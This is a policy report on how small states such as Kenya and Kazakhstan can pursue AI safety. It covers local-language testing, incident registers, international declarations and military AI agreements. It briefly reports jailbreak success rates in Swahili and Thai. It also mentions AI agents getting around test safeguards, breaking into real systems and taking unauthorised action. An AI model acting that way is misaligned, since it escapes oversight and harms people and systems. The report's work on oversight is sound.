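Models don't always do best in English. On privacy, Vij and colleagues found that one model's English answers were about 8 points worse than those in its best other language, and the other model's were about 14 points worse. Language may be only part of the problem. *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026) found that harmful requests grounded in Thai culture succeeded more often than general harmful requests in Thai. If that is true elsewhere, a small state should fund new prompts grounded in its own culture before translating old ones.

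### From an incident to a shared alert

An AI incident occurs when the use or failure of an AI system harms people, their rights, their property or a service they depend on. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not, through luck or because someone stepped in. If a hospital's triage chatbot sends home a woman who is having a heart attack, that is an incident. If a nurse overhears her symptoms and calls her back from the car park, it is a near miss, although the chatbot made the same mistake.

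A national register could handle both in the same way. The nurse fills in a short form listing the product, its version, the time, what the patient typed and what happened. An officer at the register removes the patient's name, looks for similar reports and asks the hospital to keep its logs. Testers then enter the same symptoms twenty times, in Swahili and in English, to see whether the fault recurs and whether language makes a difference. If the fault recurs, the officer tells the Singaporean firm and the American developer, and warns every other hospital that uses the product. The alert should include a precaution hospitals can take that day, such as having a nurse see everyone with chest pain. The officer also sends a copy to registers abroad, and closes the case only after testing the repair.

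Counting cases across the country matters because one hospital sees too few to notice a pattern. Suppose the chatbot misses 7% of heart attacks and each hospital has 20 heart attack patients a year. Each hospital would see one or two errors a year and could easily attribute them to chance. Thirty hospitals together would see 42 a year.

Vietnam's law comes closest to creating such a register, because hospitals must report serious incidents and developers must help to fix them. Kazakhstan requires risk management and documentation, but the evidence would mostly stay in the hospital's own files. Uzbekistan's new fine covers the misuse of personal data, so it would not bring a wrong diagnosis to anyone's attention. Kenya's AI bill would have required incident reports. For now, the country's Data Protection Act requires organisations to tell the data commissioner about serious data breaches,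 so the hospital might have to report a leak of the woman's symptoms but not the advice that endangered her.

States setting up incident reporting can copy foreign schemes. In 2025 the OECD published a voluntary common reporting framework listing 29 items that a report can contain, which would let registers in Kenya and Japan exchange cases. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

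Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU rules which found that neither requires reports of near misses or adds up related incidents that are each too small to report. A small state could do both in its own register at almost no extra cost. Near misses are useful because they are often the first warning. In July 2026, Britain's institute disclosed nineteen cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

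### What a small unit would cost

The British government started its AI safety institute with £100 million in 2023, and Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its own. Neither budget is realistic for Uzbekistan or Kenya, but a unit that tests released models in two local languages and keeps a register of incidents needs far less money.

Such a unit might have eight staff: a head, two engineers, two language specialists, two incident officers and a lawyer. At $40,000 each per year, including office space, they would cost $320,000. A round of testing with 700 prompts, five models, two languages and three repeats produces 21,000 answers. At about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer and $25 per million tokens, the developers would charge about $525. Having two people judge every answer, at three minutes each, would take 2,100 hours and cost $21,000 at $10 an hour. With four rounds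 a year, the unit would cost about $406,000, or perhaps half a million dollars with travel and computers.

The unit's annual cost would be about 5% of what the Uzbek ministry's AI loan provides each year, and about a fourteenth of Canada's annual budget. Salaries are the weakest assumption because good engineers can earn far more elsewhere, but the unit would still cost less than $1 million if everyone's pay doubled. Kenya's experience suggests that a small team can do the work, since both joint test reports appear to credit the same four Kenyan contributors.

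The unit should pay the developers' charges of $2,100 a year rather than rely on free credits from AI companies, as Adan and colleagues found several African projects did. Credits expire, and a company might not renew them after an embarrassing result.

### Whether findings change anything

One objection is that developers can ignore whatever a small unit publishes, since most evaluation bodies have no power to act on what they find. Defenders reply that developers want to know about faults, and that larger states can use good findings from smaller ones.

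The best cases for the reply come from Britain and the United States. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which the company fixed within one business day. British testers had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to engineering fixes. Anthropic described similar fixes that month. This is strong evidence because the companies themselves attributed the changes to the tests. Britain hosts no frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' definition, so a state without one can influence development. But Britain had a large budget and access that developers have not offered to Kenya.

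The evidence from smaller languages is weaker. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes a study in which about 83% of Swahili jailbreak attempts on a model from 2023 produced unsafe answers. A repeat in 2026 found that developers had largely fixed this weakness to single translated prompts, but attacks spread over several messages still drew harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the language. Developers may have responded to the published finding, or their newer models may have become better at Swahili. No government institute did the original work, so it shows at most that a finding can influence developers without government involvement.

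There is no documented case of a developer changing a model because of a test by Kenya's institute, or of a larger state forcing a developer to do so. The Kenyan fraud tasks did have a much smaller effect by becoming part of a test that the European Commission and eight governments, including Kenya's, could learn from.

A unit could collect better evidence by designing its tests for the purpose. Suppose a Kazakh team writes 600 harmful prompts, sends 300 of them to a developer with the model's answers, and keeps the other 300 secret. It also translates the secret prompts into Kyrgyz, a closely related language that nobody has complained about. At first the model fails 40% of the time on all three sets. In the next version, the failure rate is 5% on the prompts the developer saw, 15% on the secret Kazakh ones and 30% in Kyrgyz. The 10-point drop in Kyrgyz probably reflects general progress.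 The rate on the secret Kazakh prompts fell by 15 points more, which suggests that the developer worked on Kazakh as a whole. The further 10-point drop on the prompts it saw looks like the result of patches for those particular questions. The developer might have planned to improve its Kazakh anyway, so the team should also ask it to explain the change in its release notes.

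## Declarations, networks and blocs: what joining gives a state

A developer can ignore a complaint from one small country more easily than the same complaint from twenty governments. This is one reason governments sign declarations, join networks and align with larger powers. The four states have done all of these to some degree, but the agreements differ greatly in what they require of members and what members lose by ignoring them.

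### What each kind of agreement requires

A declaration is a statement that leaders publish together. It creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it risks only criticism. A convention is a treaty, so a state that ratifies it has to bring its laws and practice into line, and the other parties can question it about failures. A supply-chain pact protects the trade in goods such as chips and minerals, usually by coordinating export controls and keeping out certain suppliers. Many of these pacts are not legally binding either, but a member that breaks one can lose access to chips.

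Suppose Kenya promises other governments that its hospitals will test AI tools before using them, but they don't. If the promise is in a declaration, a journalist can write about the failure. If it is in a convention, Kenyan officials have to explain the failure to the other parties, and a patient might be able to sue under the law that put the convention into effect. A supply-chain pact would not cover hospital testing. But if a Kenyan data centre in such a pact rented its chips to a sanctioned company, the US government could react within weeks. The heaviest penalties therefore concern who can use chips, and have little to do with whether an AI system is safe to use.

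### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had got around test safeguards and broken into real systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and the first signatories, who include Presidents Tokayev of Kazakhstan and William Ruto of Kenya but no one from Uzbekistan or Vietnam. The list remains open. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the head of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, so one more may have joined. The United States, China,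 Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined.

The leaders made three demands, and only one is mainly about what their own governments should do.

| Demand | Who has to act | What Kenya or Kazakhstan could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open safety protocols, compulsory testing before release, and outside evaluators with enough access | Companies | Ask for the test evidence before buying |
| Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise in every region | Governments and regional organisations, including the signatories | Set up an incident register and share its cases |
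| Perhaps an international institution to set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds | All UN members | Vote for it, or offer to host part of it |

The demand on governments applies to Kenya and Kazakhstan, but it sets no deadline or minimum requirement, so nobody could show that either country had broken it. UN members need only "explore" an institution, which they could do by holding a single meeting.

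The two governments' later actions are a better guide. In Kenya, a Senate committee rejected the AI bill weeks after Ruto signed the Call. Ruto does not run the Senate, but signing the Call did not visibly help the bill.

*Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump's AI 'Washington Model' Global* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that on 2 October, eleven days after the Call, Tokayev proposed the voluntary White House Accord as a model for other countries and a possible basis for a UN treaty. Kazakhstan had just joined a demand for compulsory testing, whereas the Accord lets companies supervise themselves. The two positions are consistent if the Accord is a first step, which may be what Tokayev intends. But companies made the Accord's promises, and only states can make a treaty. Each member state would have to require the internal controls and outside audits from developers on its own territory,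 so almost the whole burden would fall on the United States and China. At the UN on 22 September, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Endorsing the Accord requires nothing of Kazakhstan, and it probably pleases the US government, which licenses Kazakhstan's chips.

The Call also includes a promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI, which gives poorer states a reason to sign. Worry about that gap came up repeatedly at the UN that week. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported pacing frontier development but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". A state that expects others to write the rules anyway has good reason to want that promise in the text.

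The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, welcomed the calls but wanted enforcement. In *Statement*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), asks every country to license AI development, make companies and their executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Kenya could pass a liability law or close its market, but only states that host developers can license AI development or halt the most dangerous work.

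### The Paris declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video. Official lists of who signed the resulting declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Japanese developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification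 among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text does not.

None of the four states is on either list, not even the two that signed the Call for Control. Sierra Leone is listed and is poorer than any of them, so lack of money can't explain their absence. France may not have invited them.

The signatories made promises in three areas.

**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models, covering loss of control as well as help with cyberattacks and weapons. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository. This could be a commitment if it had a date, because anyone could check whether the repository exists.

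**Accountability.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and will have ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation where appropriate, but in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changes nothing could claim to comply with this commitment. Outsiders also have no way to check a shutdown mechanism inside a company's own data centre.

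The signatories will share warnings about serious incidents and explore whether they need a new mechanism to do so. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Kenya could make good use of the whistleblower promise without signing anything. Kenyan workers labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama, so some of the people who see how developers prepare their data live in Nairobi. A protected reporting channel there could give regulators in Paris evidence they would not otherwise get. It would need a named official, a rule against retaliation by contractors and a way to pass reports to a country with power over the developer.

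States that did not sign could also download tests from the public repository. Only members would get confidential warnings and a say in the design, for example on whether near misses count as incidents. Sending two officials to eight meetings a year would cost $160,000 if each earned $40,000 and each trip cost $5,000 per person. That is about a third of the cost of the small testing unit described earlier. Meetings would also take time from testing, because the staff who know enough to be useful in them are the ones who would run the tests.

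The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA, which helped organise a 2025 campaign for international "red lines" on AI, says the declaration is weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so developers agree to evaluate a model without agreeing on any result that would stop its release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so independent evaluation might change little at either company even if they fully keep their promise.

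### What became of the Seoul commitments

The Paris signatories build on earlier promises, which have a record to examine. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, including Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models were to do so before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

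This was a better promise than anything in the Paris text because it specified a document and a deadline. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. It counted none from the other eight, which included Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

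Three of the twelve frameworks don't show that the summit had any effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the meeting. The other nine came afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the French summit began, which strongly suggests that the deadline caused them to publish when they did. xAI issued only a draft by the deadline and published its final version in August.

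It is much harder to tell whether the frameworks changed what companies trained, tested or released. A company may not run the tests it has written down, and it can rewrite its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient. The Seoul commitments are therefore the best evidence that a declaration can alter a developer's conduct, but their clear effect was on developers' written policies.

The governments made less progress. Ministers from 27 countries, including Kenya, and the EU agreed to develop proposals on frontier AI risks to discuss in France. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* noted that their statement was not specific. The statement from the French summit in February 2025 contained no risk thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

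The 2026 texts have no comparable success so far. The White House Accord, which includes an outside auditor, came eight days after the Call for Control, but it is unclear whether the Call contributed. The US government also wanted auditors, and it has far more influence over these companies than Norway, Kenya and the others. No developer has publicly cited either the Call or the Paris declaration as its reason for changing a model. The Paris declaration is less than a month old, so this is weak evidence against it. The Call was for something much bigger than a published document, and it set no deadline.

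### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention takes effect for those that ratify it once five signatories have done so, including at least three Council members.

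A party must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights. It must also provide remedies for people harmed by AI, have the risks assessed, and consider whether to ban some uses. For private companies, it can either apply the same rules or address the risks by other means. Parties report their progress to a conference of all members and settle disputes by negotiation, with no fines for breaches.

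The convention excludes national security and generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A frontier developer's unreleased models would therefore usually be excluded. Ratifying the convention would give a state detailed guidance on how its own ministries should behave but almost no influence over how companies abroad build models.

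Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Kenya took no part in drafting the treaty. Under its terms, each could join only by invitation after it takes effect, and every existing party would have to agree. The main benefit for a state like Kazakhstan would be more durable legal protections. Its 2025 law already gives people the right to know when they are dealing with AI, but parliament can repeal it. If the treaty also protected that right, repeal would mean breaking a promise to dozens of other states or formally leaving the treaty. The drawback is that officials would have to defend practices such as video surveillance to foreign reviewers, which may be why none of the four seems in a hurry to join.

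### The United Nations and the G20

Every UN member already belongs to the UN's AI process, so Uzbekistan and Vietnam are as much a part of it as Kenya and Kazakhstan. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can inspect companies or punish states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence but don't tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy.

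At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, argued for inclusivity and interoperability. Interoperability means that a company can use the same evidence to satisfy several countries' rules. This helps a small market because a developer is less likely to leave if the market's rules are cheaper to meet.

The Panel warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling". Two days later, executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The companies' support makes an agreement easier to reach, but an agreement limited to these measures would require little of them. Some governments want more, including Türkiye, whose president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. The four states would have a vote in negotiating a convention,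 but states without frontier developers could outvote the United States and still fail to bind it.

The G20 is smaller, and it includes both the United States and China. Tokayev has promised to present Kazakhstan's ideas at its summit in Miami this December, which Kazakhstan will attend as a guest. Britain takes over the presidency after that, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI. Unlike the four states, Britain has an institute that developers already allow to examine their unreleased models. Kenya can work through the African Union, which is a G20 member, and through the testing network, to which both Kenya and Britain belong. If Burnham's negotiators want African support, Kenyan officials could ask for a share of the test results in return.

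### American and Chinese groupings

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to protect AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of China, Russia, Uzbekistan and more than 25 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ не оставляет выбора* (Vesti.uz, 2026).

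The same article describes Kazakhstan as the only country in both, but it is a single source relying on a Reuters report, and Kazakhstan's tie to the American side may be looser than full membership. On Line Opinion's *Between Washington and Beijing* (2026), an essay by the former Uzbek foreign minister Vladimir Norov, says the Reuters report concerned 35 countries that had signed a US statement on AI in June. A draft State Department letter would warn them that they might not be able to take part in both Pax Silica and the Chinese initiative. As of October the department had not sent the letter, and its contents could still change.

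| | Kazakhstan | Uzbekistan | Vietnam | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, first list | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Paris declaration, list of 10 November | No | No | No | No |
| Network for testing advanced AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| UN Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WAICO | Yes, according to Vesti.uz | Yes, according to Vesti.uz | Not clear | Not clear |
| Pax Silica | Yes, according to Vesti.uz | Apparently not | Not clear | Not clear |

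Norov thinks Pax Silica and WAICO are fundamentally different. Pax Silica is mostly about securing technology, while WAICO puts more emphasis on training, access and a larger role for developing countries. WAICO looks like the better fit for Uzbekistan, which has few advanced chips to lose and millions of people to train. But anyone can download Chinese open-weight models without joining, so membership has to bring more than the models to be worth a dispute with the United States.

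Kazakhstan has more to lose. The 55,000 chips planned for Ekibastuz that probably still need American approval would earn about $1.65 billion a year at the government's forecast rents. Training courses from Shanghai seem very unlikely to make up for losing that income.

In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which summarises a Financial Times report and does not name the eight. Joining such a pact would conflict with Vietnam's long-standing policy of not siding with one country against another. The pact's safeguards are meant to keep technology away from a rival, so a member could comply fully and still let its hospitals use an untested chatbot.

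Kenya's most useful invitation may have been to the G7. SecurityWeek reported that Kenya was a guest at the June 2026 summit in Evian. Leaders there discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other nations access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The need for such a scheme was clear that month because the US had restricted foreign governments, companies and individuals from using two Anthropic models, as MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* describes. Kenya could face the same restrictions as the EU, and even if it became a trusted partner, the US could withdraw that status whenever it chose.

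### Whether states that both sides court can bargain

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that countries in the middle of this rivalry benefit from it. The paper calls them "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. Nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its answers, so rivals can't check each other's models by looking inside and have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. In Tran's view, a state with respected institutions for this work can become useful to both sides.

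Each country Tran studies uses a different method. South Korea delays its choices and keeps both relationships open. Singapore cooperates with each power on particular subjects and writes rules compatible with everyone else's. India changes the terms of the discussion, for example by using its 2023 G20 presidency to put development and inclusion at the centre.

South Korea is the most concrete case, and it also shows that Washington can withdraw such gains. After the US restricted chip equipment exports to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Tran acknowledges that these depended on American executive discretion. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would end them, and it later moved the companies to yearly approvals. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Biden administration's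 chip rules as a gain, but the Trump administration dropped those rules days before companies had to comply.

South Korea makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips, and this was still the best it could get. Vietnam has about one percent of chip assembly, packaging and testing. None of the four has Singapore's data cables or its reputation as a regulator. Tran's definition of a swing state requires substantial technical capacity. Kazakhstan comes closest to meeting it because of its minerals, power supply and position between the powers, but its bargaining strength is in inputs to data centres.

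A rival offer helps a state even when it is the weaker one. In an invented example, the American package is worth $300 million a year to a state and the Chinese package $200 million, and the state can have only one. The state will accept American conditions that cost it up to $100 million a year, but above that it would do better with China. The Chinese offer therefore protects the state from the harshest American terms, and Washington has a reason to keep its conditions below that limit because it doesn't want to push Central Asia towards Beijing. Norov expects the countries of the region to resist choosing for as long as they can.

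The rivalry between the United States and China does not put pressure on developers. Both countries offer chips, models, training and investment, but neither offers to make its own companies test more carefully. A state that demanded this from Washington could not point to a better offer from Beijing. Competition might even weaken safeguards, if each side tries to win partners by asking fewer questions about how they will use the technology.

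A state in this position would do better to ask for something that requires very little of the other side. Kazakhstan could use its next chip agreement to request a summary of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's results on any model its ministries use, and a warning when a later test finds a serious fault. The developer would not have to change anything, but a hospital in Astana would learn of the fault at the same time as one in Boston.

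## Commitments on military AI

Most of states' AI rules and agreements do not cover armed forces. Vietnam's AI law, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention all exclude AI used only for defence. This gap is large because an army can use AI even if its country has no frontier developer. Kazakhstan, for example, agreed in 2022 to build Turkish Anka drones on its territory. Software that recognises vehicles from the air can run on a small computer inside a drone, so an army can buy it from an arms maker without dealing with OpenAI or Google.

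A promise about such software could therefore save lives without affecting frontier developers. Frontier models have also entered warfare, but mainly through the largest buyer, the Pentagon. Ariga (2026) writes in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* that Claude remained embedded in American targeting operations in Iran after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for deploying frontier models within 30 days of public release.

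An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Most military AI only sorts surveillance footage or recommends targets, and a person decides, at least formally, whether to attack.

### What a state can promise about its own forces

Suppose an army buys twenty armed drones with software that picks out vehicles and recommends which ones to attack. The defence ministry could promise that an officer will authorise every strike, that lawyers will review each new weapon, that engineers will test it before use, that the army will keep records for investigators, and that it will not buy certain systems. The ministry commands the army, so it can keep all five promises. But they differ in cost, in how well outsiders could check them, and in how likely the ministry would be to keep them under pressure.

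Human authorisation matters most and is the hardest to show. If the software recommends 100 targets in an eight-hour shift, one officer has less than five minutes for each, including time to look for civilians. A serious promise would limit how many recommendations an officer may handle. It would also specify what happens when the enemy jams the radio link, since the army must then either lose the drone or let it finish the attack alone. The ministry could allow the drone to finish only against a target an officer had already approved. The wreckage would not show whether the army had followed this rule, and a losing army would be very tempted to break it.

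Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Kenya are already obliged to review the legality of new weapons, and doing so takes few resources. All four have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) notes that Article 36 of the protocol requires many states to conduct such reviews. A promise to review weapons would therefore add nothing to their obligations. Publishing the review procedure would be more useful, especially if it showed who can stop a purchase and whether a software update requires a new review.

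Testing has to reflect the places where the army will fight. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95% of military trucks and 95% of civilian ones. On a road with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian trucks, it would flag nine or ten military trucks and about 50 civilian ones, so more than four in five of the trucks it flagged would be civilian. A seller that tested it on equal numbers of each could honestly advertise 95% accuracy. The army can discover this problem by testing the software on recorded footage of its own roads, without firing anything. It has good reason to keep the detailed results secret, because an enemy could learn what the software misses, but it could still publish who ran the test and which version they tested.

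Keeping records costs very little. The army needs to store the images, the software version, the recommendation, the officer's decision and the time of each, and its contract has to guarantee access to logs that the seller might otherwise control. Journalists won't see these files, but a military prosecutor or a parliamentary committee could if the law gave them the right. The ministry could also publish how many strikes it investigated each year.

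A refusal to buy autonomous drones may be hard to check. Large drones are hard to hide, but the feature that makes them autonomous may be a software setting, which the seller could add in an update to aircraft the army already owns. To prevent this, the ministry would have to forbid updates without its consent. Allies can cause a similar problem. Ariga compares military AI with the F-35 fighter, whose foreign buyers depend on American software, and warns that allied forces could end up using systems that have not passed the reviews they publicly support.

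A refusal would probably not change what the manufacturer builds, either, because a drone maker could lock the autonomous mode only on the drones it sells to Kazakhstan.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) to discuss military AI more broadly than the UN talks on autonomous weapons. About sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text, a Call to Action, in The Hague in February 2023. In it, REAIM (2023) invited governments to write national frameworks for military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 of the 96 countries present backed a Blueprint for Action. The United States was among them but China was not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*.

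At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 attending states endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China did. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, blame uncertainty about relations with Washington, which makes governments reluctant to sign principles that a great power might later oppose. Ariga adds that states fear accepting limits that their competitors don't accept. The list of endorsing states in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since grown to 45, which narrows the drop in endorsements since Seoul to about a quarter.

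Four of the five promises have some counterpart in the 2026 text. REAIM (2026) invites states to conduct legal reviews, promote robust testing, maintain audit trails, and ensure that AI used to support decisions does not replace human judgement. It doesn't rule out any weapon, so a state could endorse it and still buy any weapon on the market. The easiest item to check is the suggestion that each state name a responsible official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, because anyone can see whether a government has announced a name. Even here, REAIM only encourages states to act and sets no date. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued more broadly that the Seoul text would achieve little unless governments paid to carry it out.

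Kenya has done far more on military AI than the other three. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, endorsed the 2024 and 2026 texts and will host the next summit in 2027, the first in Africa, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026). If Kenya named its official and published its weapons review procedure before the 2027 summit, it would have made two commitments that anyone could check. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam are not on the 2026 list of endorsers.

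None of the four appears among the more than fifty states that had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy by late 2024. The declaration, launched in 2023, is also voluntary. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the declaration's training work, which would help an army with few engineers more than another set of principles would.

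Ariga proposes giving such principles some force through Pax Silica, whose members could make common rules on testing, audits and incident reports a condition of access to shared computing and joint projects. The Netherlands makes advanced chip equipment and South Korea makes memory chips, both of which the United States needs. Kenya and Uzbekistan have no comparable supplies to withhold. The Pentagon would resist new conditions, however, because its strategy holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

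### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of an expert group's draft text. The organization also counted 130 states that had at some point supported a legally binding instrument.

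The parties met in Geneva in November for a review conference that could have opened treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the draft mandate was to "elaborate" an instrument, without the prohibitions.

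The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The Red Cross has the better case, because either Russia or the United States could still veto a decision in 2028.

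Before the conference, at a Red Cross round table in Astana, Kazakh officials called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons and for a binding new protocol to the convention, according to Kazakhstan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regional Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems was Discussed in Astana* (2025). Uzbek officials also attended, and participants saw a chance to develop a common Central Asian position. Kazakhstan disagreed with Russia, its military ally, but risked little by doing so, since Russia could block the protocol on its own. The ban would also affect very few weapons if a drone that needs one tap from an officer does not count as "fully" autonomous.

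Vietnam signed the convention in 1981 but never ratified it, and Kenya has not joined, so neither could block or approve decisions in Geneva. The table shows how unevenly the four countries have joined military agreements. It includes two older kinds of agreement that offer precedents for AI.

| | REAIM text, 2026 | US-led declaration | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Mine Ban Treaty | Nuclear-weapon-free zone |
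|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | No | No | Party | No | Central Asia |
| Uzbekistan | No | No | Party | No | Central Asia |
| Vietnam | No | No | Signed only | No | Southeast Asia |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Yes | Africa |

The majority could bypass the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign for a treaty, points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that already accept the draft as a basis for talks would be enough. Some of them might hesitate, however, because defying Washington and Moscow over procedure is a bigger step than accepting a draft. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention.

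### The Mine Ban Treaty

Campaigners against landmines took their effort outside the same convention after its parties agreed to only modest new limits on anti-personnel mines in May 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 did.

The process that produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty worked partly because no government had a veto. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, the other governments refused and it did not join. Most of the signatories' armies had little need for the mines, and the rule was simple enough for any sergeant to understand. The parties went on to destroy more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

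The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and had used almost none since 1991, so the treaty did not cause that restraint, although the stigma it created may have helped to prolong it. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine some in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had kept the ban for years, but then left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack and expected to need mines.

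Kenya belongs to the treaty and hosted its first review conference in Nairobi in 2004, where the parties adopted a five-year plan of 70 numbered actions. That plan would be a good model for the 2027 REAIM summit.

African governments also have a reason to act early. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, cites cluster munitions as a warning. These foreign-made weapons did lasting harm to African civilians, and their bomblets were already in the ground when smaller states led a ban in 2008, again outside the UN convention.

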